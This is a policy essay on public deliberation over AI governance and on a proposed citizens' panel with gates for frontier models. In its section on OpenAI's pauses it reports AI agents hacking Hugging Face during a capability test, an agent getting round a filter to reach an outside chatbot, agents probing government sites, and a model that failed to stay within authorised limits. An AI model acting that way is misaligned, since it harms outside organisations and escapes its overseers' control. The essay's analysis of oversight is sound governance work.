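In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles chosen by its staff that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones, to help choose rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

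The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas, and turned the statements with broad support into a new constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar model on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. Comparing the models gives an unusually direct measure of the public's influence, which isn't possible for repositories because nobody can build two just to compare them.

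But the model with the public's rules was an experiment, and the 2023 exercise had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products. The company decided which of the public's ideas to use and for how long. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, written by its own staff with comments from outside experts.

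#### OpenAI's two attempts

In 2023, OpenAI started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not be binding. The teams produced methods and prototypes rather than a public verdict on a particular rule, so the programme is better understood as research into how to consult the public.

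In August 2025 OpenAI published a more direct test called collective alignment. About 1,000 people in several countries compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI looked for disagreements between these preferences and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others, and gave its reasons, a clearer reply than most governments have given to comments on AI.

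The participants had little control over the process. OpenAI chose the questions and wrote the changes to the document. People gave their opinions individually and had no chance to change each other's minds or propose a subject the company had left out. The exercise was a better test of whether the existing rules suited people than of whether the company was writing rules about the right things.

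Neither company asked the public whether it should train a more powerful model, or what evidence it should have first. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) suggest assemblies that could refuse consent for training on people's data, but nobody has yet tried one.

### Panels, classrooms and a summit

A few organisers have used mini-publics instead of surveys or written comments. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of ministers, 60 people chosen by lottery met over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. Negotiators had already agreed the EU's main law on AI the previous December, so the panel could comment on how the law was applied and on later policy, but it met too late to influence what the law said. Belgium could pass on the panel's messages but could not make the other governments follow them.

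Britain's People's Panel on AI came closer to frontier risks. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Davies (2026) reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that members of the public on the panel spent four days watching the summit's webcasts, going to related events and questioning experts who had attended. Davies works for Connected by Data, the British organisation that organised the panel and campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI. He thinks the panel's recommendations added depth to the summit's discussions. That may be true, but the panel met alongside the summit and was not part of it, and the governments attending had no duty to reply.

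A less ambitious British project seems to have had a clearer effect. In 2025 England's Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools. Teachers used a ready-made toolkit to run discussions in their classrooms, including with students who had additional educational needs. In six weeks the project collected views from more than 1,000 students, who stressed that AI should not damage their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools.

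The claim comes from the organisers, who wanted the project to succeed, and there's no record of what the department would have written without it. Still, the conditions for influence were good, because the department had standards to write and had asked for the students' views, and the students knew more about being taught than the officials did.

Taiwan's digital ministry has also commissioned discussions meant to help the government write policy. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* describes these "Alignment Assemblies", which combine Polis with meetings of professionals and the public to find out which issues around generative AI are most contentious.

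### The Citizens' Track and the UN

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so it could not require governments to change their priorities.

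In *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, Chagas (2026) points out that the Dialogue reaches organisations that can take part in international meetings, but not the communities most exposed to AI. Her example is quilombola communities in Rio de Janeiro, descended from people who escaped slavery, who associate AI with the risk of surveillance. An open call for submissions does little to involve people who have never heard of the UN process or don't trust it.

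The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is an attempt to fill this gap. Connected by Data, the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation launched it with a white paper on the day the Dialogue opened. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organisers of international AI meetings to create "docking points", set places in the official process where they must consider evidence from public deliberation.

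In their submission to the UN, the organisers suggested exhibiting the results of earlier public dialogues at the July meeting and letting citizens' groups question experts there by video. For the 2027 Dialogue, they wanted the UN to identify questions that needed wider discussion and invite assemblies around the world to consider them. Later meetings might also have a permanent link to a transnational civic assembly, which could contribute to the agenda beforehand.

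The organisers' most useful proposal may be for the Citizens' Track to record how public contributions affected the Dialogue and report the results to contributors. They also want affected communities to help check whether governments keep any commitments they make. Without these steps, a docking point could guarantee that the public is heard, but not that anyone responds.

The campaign has made a modest start, with an official side event at the Dialogue and a display of the PAVE Case Book at a neighbouring exhibition. A meeting on 8 July then worked on the design of the Citizens' Track, among other subjects. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* lists 180 attendees from civil society, foundations, standards bodies, universities, governments, companies and think tanks. The list has no category for ordinary citizens, which is normal for a planning meeting but slightly awkward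 for one that was helping to design a Citizens' Track.

The next steps had no dedicated budget at the end of July, according to Connected by Data (2026). The organisers nevertheless hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, and in September they held workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's new co-chairs were planning its second session in November. They could therefore still agree to docking points before the assemblies meet.

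### How the processes compare

The table leaves out OpenAI's 2023 grants and Taiwan's assemblies. The UN entry covers the written submissions, because the Citizens' Track has not yet held its assemblies.

| Process | Was the choice still open? | Did anyone have to answer? | Was there a reasoned reply? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Largely: what safeguards to adopt | No | Partly, in an interim response | A temporary expert group |
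| People's Panel, Britain, 2023 | No specific choice | No | No | Unclear |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Yes, for an experimental model | No | Partly, in published research | The test model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| Colombia, 2024 | Hardly: the plan was nearly finished | No | No | Nothing visible |
| United States, 2024 | Yes: whether to restrict open models | No | No | Unclear |
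| Belgium, 2024 | Partly: the EU had agreed its main law | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| English schools, 2025 | Yes: standards for AI in schools | No, but the department asked for the advice | Unclear | The standards, according to the organisers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes: parts of the Model Spec | No | Yes | Some of the Model Spec |
| Canada, 2025 | Partly: how to speed up adoption, not whether | No | No, only a summary of themes | Unclear |
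| UN Dialogue, 2026 | Partly: what to discuss and how | No | A summary of the discussions | Unclear |

None of the ten decision-makers had committed in advance to respond, though several did. The clearest changes came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the English schools project, where the sponsor controlled a document it could easily rewrite, but these changes were fairly small. Amending a paragraph about how a chatbot should behave is much easier than delaying its release.

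Only two of the ten consultations dealt mainly with frontier AI. The American consultation asked whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models, and the People's Panel discussed a summit on frontier risks but had no particular decision to advise on. The other eight were mostly about how models should behave, how people should use them, or how governments should regulate and promote them. None of the ten asked whether or when to build more powerful models.

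The other consultations still have value. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and Australians have good reason to care how insurers and welfare offices use AI. But sponsors tend to ask about things they are willing to change. For example, a company that intends to train its next model will ask what the model should say, and a government that wants faster adoption will ask how to achieve it.

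### The case for starting small

The organisers of the Citizens' Track think the public can begin with something smaller than a global assembly on the hardest question. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies, which need increasing amounts of time, preparation and trained help. A school or library could hold a short conversation within a month, while a formal assembly needs a lottery, expert witnesses and a substantial budget.

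Davies argues that small local dialogues reach people whom formal or online consultations miss, including those who don't use AI but whose workplaces, schools or hospitals do. Local organisations already have their trust. He also thinks that communities should make decisions about AI at the lowest level that makes sense, and that discussing a familiar use of AI helps people understand the wider debate. The UN would only have to show that it was willing to listen, as the Department for Education did with the students, and would not have to organise the dialogues itself.

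Hundreds of small events would also train facilitators and show which explanations confuse people before anyone spent several million pounds on a larger assembly. A failed discussion in one library would do less damage than a failed national assembly.

Hundreds of small groups aren't a representative sample, because the groups will probably come from places with more active organisations and more interest in AI. Somebody will also have to combine the groups' conclusions, and Canada's experience shows how easily a summary can hide disagreement. The toolkit could reduce this problem by asking every group to record how many people held each view and the minority's reasons.

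A harder problem is that community assemblies lack power over AI development. A school can decide whether its teachers use AI to mark homework, so a discussion there can change something within weeks, but no school, library or town council can decide whether a company trains a more capable model. If community assemblies discuss frontier risks, they will need a government or a developer to act on their conclusions, and so far none has offered to.

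## Designing a staged consultation on frontier AI

A consultation on whether to build or release a more powerful AI model would differ greatly from one on where to put nuclear waste. Private companies in rival countries make these decisions about AI, so no single government can bind them all. No local council can veto a model the way Östhammar could have vetoed a repository. Developers keep much of the evidence secret, sometimes to protect their business and sometimes because publishing it would help attackers.

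Some steps are also permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Theft also puts copies beyond the developer's control. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies.

The technology also changes while people are still discussing it, which is probably the hardest of these problems to design around.

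### How far AI moves during a consultation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Four months is a reasonable middle estimate of the doubling time.

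If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Doubling time | Three-week session | Six-month assembly | Three-year study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.2 times | 4.2 times | About 5,000 times |
| 4 months | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 35 times |

Canada spent three years comparing ways to manage its nuclear waste. Suppose a similar study of AI began when the best model could do tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and that this task length doubled every four months. After three years, the best model would be able to do tasks of about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. By the end of a six-month assembly, the task length would be 45 hours, and by the end of a three-week session it would be 18.

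These figures show how quickly a briefing could go out of date, but they are poor forecasts. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is already hard to follow. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to how long a model can work. And progress could speed up. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* lists a METR assessment that found progress at Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80 per cent of it coming from AI. If the doubling time fell to two months, horizons would grow eightfold during a six-month assembly.

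A sponsor can use the same formula to set a time limit. If it wants the horizon to grow by no more than a quarter between the first briefing and the developer's reply, it has *d* × log₂(1.25), which is 39 days if the horizon doubles every four months and 29 days at METR's faster rate. That is long enough to answer a narrow question if the participants have already learned the basics.

Questions about how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it, go out of date much more slowly, because people's answers needn't change whenever a new model appears. A slow assembly can therefore still set general rules, as long as a faster body applies them to particular models.

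### Data centres and the local veto

Frontier AI depends on data centres, which a community can refuse to host. American towns and counties control local land use, so they can reject a planning application or suspend new ones with a moratorium, and some have done so. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) notes that public opposition to data centres is growing.

Some of this opposition has merged with fear of the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jasmine Sun, a writer who had been covering data centres, says in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* that people were already very alarmed about them in mid-August, before most had heard much about the attack. The two worries then combined, and people who had distrusted AI safety researchers began to agree with them.

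A local veto over a data centre is still a poor way to control the risk from an AI model. The council considers water, electricity, noise and tax revenue. It has no access to the models that will run in the building, some of which may not exist yet, and the same computers could run a translation service or train a frontier model.

The developer also needs only one town to agree. If it approaches ten towns and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. This assumes that the towns decide independently, which a national campaign could change. A repository search also needs only one willing community, but finding one is the purpose of the search. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to build gains nothing from a town's refusal if the developer trains the model in the next county.

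If enough towns across the country refused data centers, computing power could become scarce and AI could slow down. But this would hold back harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and might move some of the data centers abroad. Nor can a town that votes yes consent on behalf of everyone else the model might harm. The veto is useful for its intended purpose of letting residents bargain over the building.

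### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, responded that month by proposing a global citizens' assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American companies are racing each other and cite a second race, with China, as a reason not to accept binding rules.

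Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only because the others might leave first. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

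Some invented payoffs show how this works.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* to you and racing is worth 4. Slowing down is therefore the better choice if *p* is above 0.4. Both sides can slow down without a world government forcing them, as long as each is confident enough that the other will too.

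Landemore and Tang say that this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would help with verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want the witness to be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and governments.

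Their argument depends on the payoffs, though. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, you would race even when certain that the rival would slow down, so a trustworthy witness would change nothing. President Trump seems to see the race this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That may be right, but a witness can't prove it to a government that believes otherwise.

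#### From online consultation to assembly

The idea of a global assembly on AI predates the current debate about the pace of AI development. Landemore (2023), in a proposal with Tang and Andrew Sorota, called for global, democratic ways to govern AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, presented an assembly as a counterweight to national rivalry. They noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though initially to discuss climate change.

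A month before the joint essay, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a plan with three parts that move at different speeds. Chatbots would first ask people around the world what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

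Landemore calls the United Nations the "natural convener" of that last assembly. The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. She also thinks that countries and companies that refused to take part would face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips.

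A coalition's threat to withhold AI computing capacity would be weak against the United States, which already has most of it. The US holds about 75 per cent of the world's capacity, compared with 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the EU, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

The fast first part of the plan also relies on the companies whose products are under discussion. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. If such models summarise what humanity wants, they may understate how much people differ. Her later stages would let people correct the summary, but only if there is time to hold them.

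### Frazier's constitution council

Frazier's June 2026 proposal is much narrower, and an American government could probably set it up sooner. A lottery would choose a council of 100 people from across the United States to serve for two years. After a three-month briefing on AI, they would select three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude.

Developers, universities and non-profits could submit these documents, as could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check the submissions for serious gaps and evaluate models trained on them. The council would choose among the submissions but not write any itself.

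No developer would have to use any of the three constitutions. But the federal government would buy only models trained on one of them, and Frazier expects few developers to give up those contracts. He also thinks large firms and other buyers would start to prefer the same standard.

The timetable is a weak point. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 1.7-fold during the briefing and 64-fold during the council's two-year term. To address this, Frazier would let CAISI recall the council and suggest amendments if models advanced beyond what a constitution covered. But the council would then depend on a government agency to tell it when its work was out of date. Experts from government and industry would also write the council's training materials, giving developers influence over the briefing before the council made any decisions.

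A constitution also sets out how a model should behave, not whether a developer should build or release it. Frazier says constitutions are very effective, but a developer still needs evidence that a particular model follows its constitution under pressure, and the council would not judge that evidence.

| | Landemore and Tang | Frazier |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it? | The UN, in Landemore's earlier plan | The federal government, with CAISI compiling the briefing |
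| What does it decide? | It acts as a witness to a shared slowdown | Which three constitutions qualify |
| What makes anyone comply? | Confidence that rivals are also slowing down, and the cost of being left out | Access to federal contracts |

The two proposals could work together, because Frazier deals with a model's values and Landemore and Tang deal with the pace of development. But neither gives the public a regular say in whether a particular model should go ahead.

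### A design with gates

A workable design could combine the nuclear programmes' gates and published replies with Frazier's trained, standing group of citizens. The numbers below are suggestions, and nobody has tried the whole arrangement.

An independent public commission would run the consultation, as France's CNDP does for large projects. A levy on developers would pay for it, so that a company couldn't withdraw its money after a verdict it disliked.

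#### The standing panel

The panel would have 300 members, chosen by lottery and balanced by age, sex, region and level of concern about AI. They would serve for 18 months, with a third replaced every six months. The commission would draw 100 of them by lot to answer each question. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a result between 40 and 60 per cent should count as no clear verdict.

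Three weeks is short, but people can work quickly if the question is specific. In Taiwan, 447 people chosen by lottery met in 44 online rooms to deliberate on deepfake advertisements (fake videos of real people, here used mainly for scams). An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and Tang reports that 85 per cent agreed on three measures. Tang was closely involved in Taiwan's digital policy, so this is partly an insider's account. The subject was also easier than frontier AI, because most people know what a scam advertisement looks like. Organisers first had to send 200,000 text messages to find participants, a slow step that a standing panel avoids.

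#### Thresholds agreed in advance

The panel's first job would take several months and would not concern any particular model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary people are well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, setting limits on emergency action in advance, and reviewing afterwards whether officials kept to them. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists and speed and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

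The panel would therefore agree in advance on what should stop a project and what should restart it. The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading developers have already set their own thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

Agreeing on a threshold may be difficult. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who takes part in ModelTalk, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Frazier also warns against rules that depend on technical features such as a model's number of parameters. Thresholds based on events avoid some of this difficulty. For instance, work could stop if a model enters a computer system without permission, or if independent testers can't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

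#### A question at each gate

| Gate | Question for the panel | If there is no clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a new model tools and internet access inside the company | Are the safeguards good enough to protect outsiders? | The developer waits |
| Releasing it to customers | Who should have it first, and for what? | The developer may go ahead |
| Publishing the weights | Is the evidence strong enough for a step nobody can reverse? | The developer waits |
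| Restarting after an incident | Has the developer met the conditions set beforehand? | The developer waits |

The last column shows the default when the panel is undecided, which is no if a mistake could be permanent or immediately harm outsiders, and yes if the developer can withdraw the model. A divided panel could hold back every product for as long as it stayed divided if the default were no at every gate, as some people would want.

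Gates have to be rare, so the commission should convene the panel only for models that cross a threshold. If twelve developers each reached four gates a year, the commission would need 48 three-week sessions, enough to keep nearly three groups of 100 people busy all year. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests running several juries in parallel on different parts of the problem, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. That would add capacity, but more people would need training.

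#### Secret evidence

About a dozen specialists with security clearance would examine evidence that the panel couldn't see. They would write a public summary of their findings, their level of confidence, their disagreements, and the kinds of material they had left out. The commission could also clear three or four panel members, chosen by lot, to read the full evidence and tell the others whether the summary was fair. These members wouldn't understand every technical detail, but they could notice if the summary left out inconvenient evidence.

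The group would also have to check that the model tested was the one released. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't currently confirm that the system in a safety test is the one they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. Tang compares this with software whose components each have a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. The group could record a model's hash before testing and compare it with the released version's. A match would show that the developer hadn't swapped the model, but not that the tests were any good.

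#### The developer's reply

The specialists would have one week to write their summary, and the panel would have the next two weeks to question them and vote. The developer would then have two weeks to publish a reply, signed by someone with the power to decide differently. In it, the developer would have to state what it adopted or refused, and what evidence would change its answer. The whole process would take 35 days, four fewer than the 39-day limit.

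#### Making developers take part

Voluntary promises could start the process, but a company could drop them when they became expensive. Wiblin thinks that after the November 2026 elections an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the US Senate. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs of veto-proof majorities for a few measures, including mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress. A duty to reply to a citizens' panel would add fairly little to a duty to report incidents, and would be much easier to pass than a power to stop a model.

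Other countries could set conditions for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, describes a proposal for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil and the members of the EU to require testing before release and independent audits in return for access to their combined markets. They could also require developers to reply to the panel. This uses the same incentive as Frazier's federal contracts but doesn't need Washington's agreement. It wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

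### OpenAI's pauses as a test case

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 show where this design would have helped. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company says it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills before any public release. A gate placed only at release would have come too late, so the first gate comes when a model gets tools and internet access.

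Under the design, the attack would have crossed a threshold and the affected work would have stopped at once, without a vote. The panel would then have considered what OpenAI would have to demonstrate before restarting the work. It would have given its verdict on 10 August, and OpenAI's reply would have been due on 24 August.

In reality OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restart. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The panel would have finished four days before that date. The public would have known the restart conditions before the run began and could have checked whether OpenAI met them.

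But a panel voting on 10 August would not have had all the evidence. METR published its investigation on 26 August and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Sun recalls that the later reports made the incident look much worse than people had thought. The panel might therefore have set conditions that were too weak. The design also needs a rule that important new evidence automatically reopens the verdict.

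Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports a second incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI didn't need a panel's order to take either step, and a panel would have been too slow to give one.

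The panel would have been more useful in setting conditions for the restart. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the company to judge whether it had met its own condition. A panel could have asked for a condition that outsiders could check, such as a month of tests in which independent specialists tried and failed to help an agent escape.

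Then, on 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A panel that opposed the release would have appeared successful, but it would have had no effect on that decision if OpenAI was going to shelve the model anyway. The panel might still have settled what would justify releasing the model later, and whether OpenAI's own staff should keep using it in the meantime.

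The design would also have struggled to keep up with the incidents. Hendrix notes that agents from Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026 as well. Separate sessions on each incident would have taken up much of the panel's year, so setting one condition for all three companies would have made more sense.

### Who might capture the panel

Developers have a lot of money at stake, so they would try to influence any panel whose verdict could delay a model. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that choosing people at random protects a panel from capture. It helps, since a company can't fund the campaign of someone who doesn't know they will be chosen. But members of a standing panel serve for 18 months, which gives lobbyists time to find them. Drawing 100 of the 300 members shortly before each session would make lobbying more expensive, and a public record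 of every contact with a developer would also help.

The specialists are easier for a developer to influence because there are so few of them. ModelTalk's hosts discuss METR's "monopoly on trust" and the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. Drawing part of the technical group by lot from qualified researchers would make it harder for a developer to know whom to cultivate. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many qualified people have worked for a developer or hope to.

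A government could also ignore the panel, and people who had never heard of it would be unlikely to object. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to mini-publics and too little to the lasting groups through which people form opinions and act together. This is a good reason to publish the panel's evidence in a form that unions, churches and campaign groups can use, since they will outlast the panel and can put pressure on a minister or a company.

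### Would they understand enough?

Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and professor, says he is terrified of what democracies do when they regulate something people don't understand, particularly out of fear. He wants "good solutions, not popular ones" (Schlott, *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*) and worries that politicians will exploit the subject to win elections.

This argument is stronger against referendums and campaign promises than against a panel chosen by lottery. Panel members don't face re-election, and they hear replies to the frightening claims. They have to judge whether the developer has explained why a model escaped from a test, without having to work out the cause themselves, and what should happen if the explanation is wrong. The Swiss panel similarly asked who would stop a repository if the risks became unacceptable.

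The 100 participants could still make bad decisions, for instance by giving too much weight to whoever spoke last. The commission could split them into two groups that hear the evidence in different orders, and treat the result as unclear if the groups' verdicts were far apart.

### How much delay is acceptable

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that time for deliberation is perhaps an intentional way to slow things down "just enough". The opposing view is that delay also postpones benefits, such as new medicines, and that the people who would have benefited won't be on the panel to object. If the horizon doubles every four months, stopping all work for 35 days leaves it about 18 per cent shorter than it would have been. Work needn't stop if the wait is at a release gate, because the developer can continue its research while only the customers wait.

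Most AI products would never reach a gate. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Translation is safe enough to keep accelerating, while systems that nobody understands need checks that can keep up with them. General-purpose models are the hard cases, because a model that translates well may also be good at finding weaknesses in software.

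The public seems willing to accept slower AI development. Hendrix reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Wiblin says four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. This makes delay easier to defend politically, but the panel would have to weigh a particular delay against a particular benefit, which poll respondents haven't had to do.

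### The rival's advantage

If American developers wait at gates and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese developers may catch up. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports Amodei's view that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. Two gates a year, each stopping work for 35 days, would use up 70 days of that lead. Whether American developers could stop for that long depends on the size of the lead, which nobody can state exactly if Lambert is right about measuring the frontier.

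Applying the gates to every developer that sells in the American market would help, because no company would then lose to a more reckless one at home. David Sacks, the White House science adviser, told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei prefers regulation that covers all the American frontier developers. Better security would also protect the lead, since a rival that can steal the weights shares in the gains from racing ahead.

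Landemore and Tang's global assembly is meant to help with China, which is still a problem. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States and about 17 per cent in China, so a representative assembly of 1,000 would have roughly 40 American and 170 Chinese members. The United States, with three quarters of the computing power, would have about 4 per cent of the seats. Its government would be unlikely to accept such an assembly's authority, and many Americans would doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. The Chinese government has its own objections. In September 2026 its foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

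A smaller consultation might avoid some of these problems. The United States and China could each run a panel on the same question, such as what evidence should be required before a model gets unrestricted internet access, and publish the answer. If the answers matched, negotiators would have a standard that neither side had imposed on the other, although specialists would still have to verify that both sides kept to it. The two governments reached a limited agreement without a citizens' assembly in November 2024, when they agreed not to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to AI.
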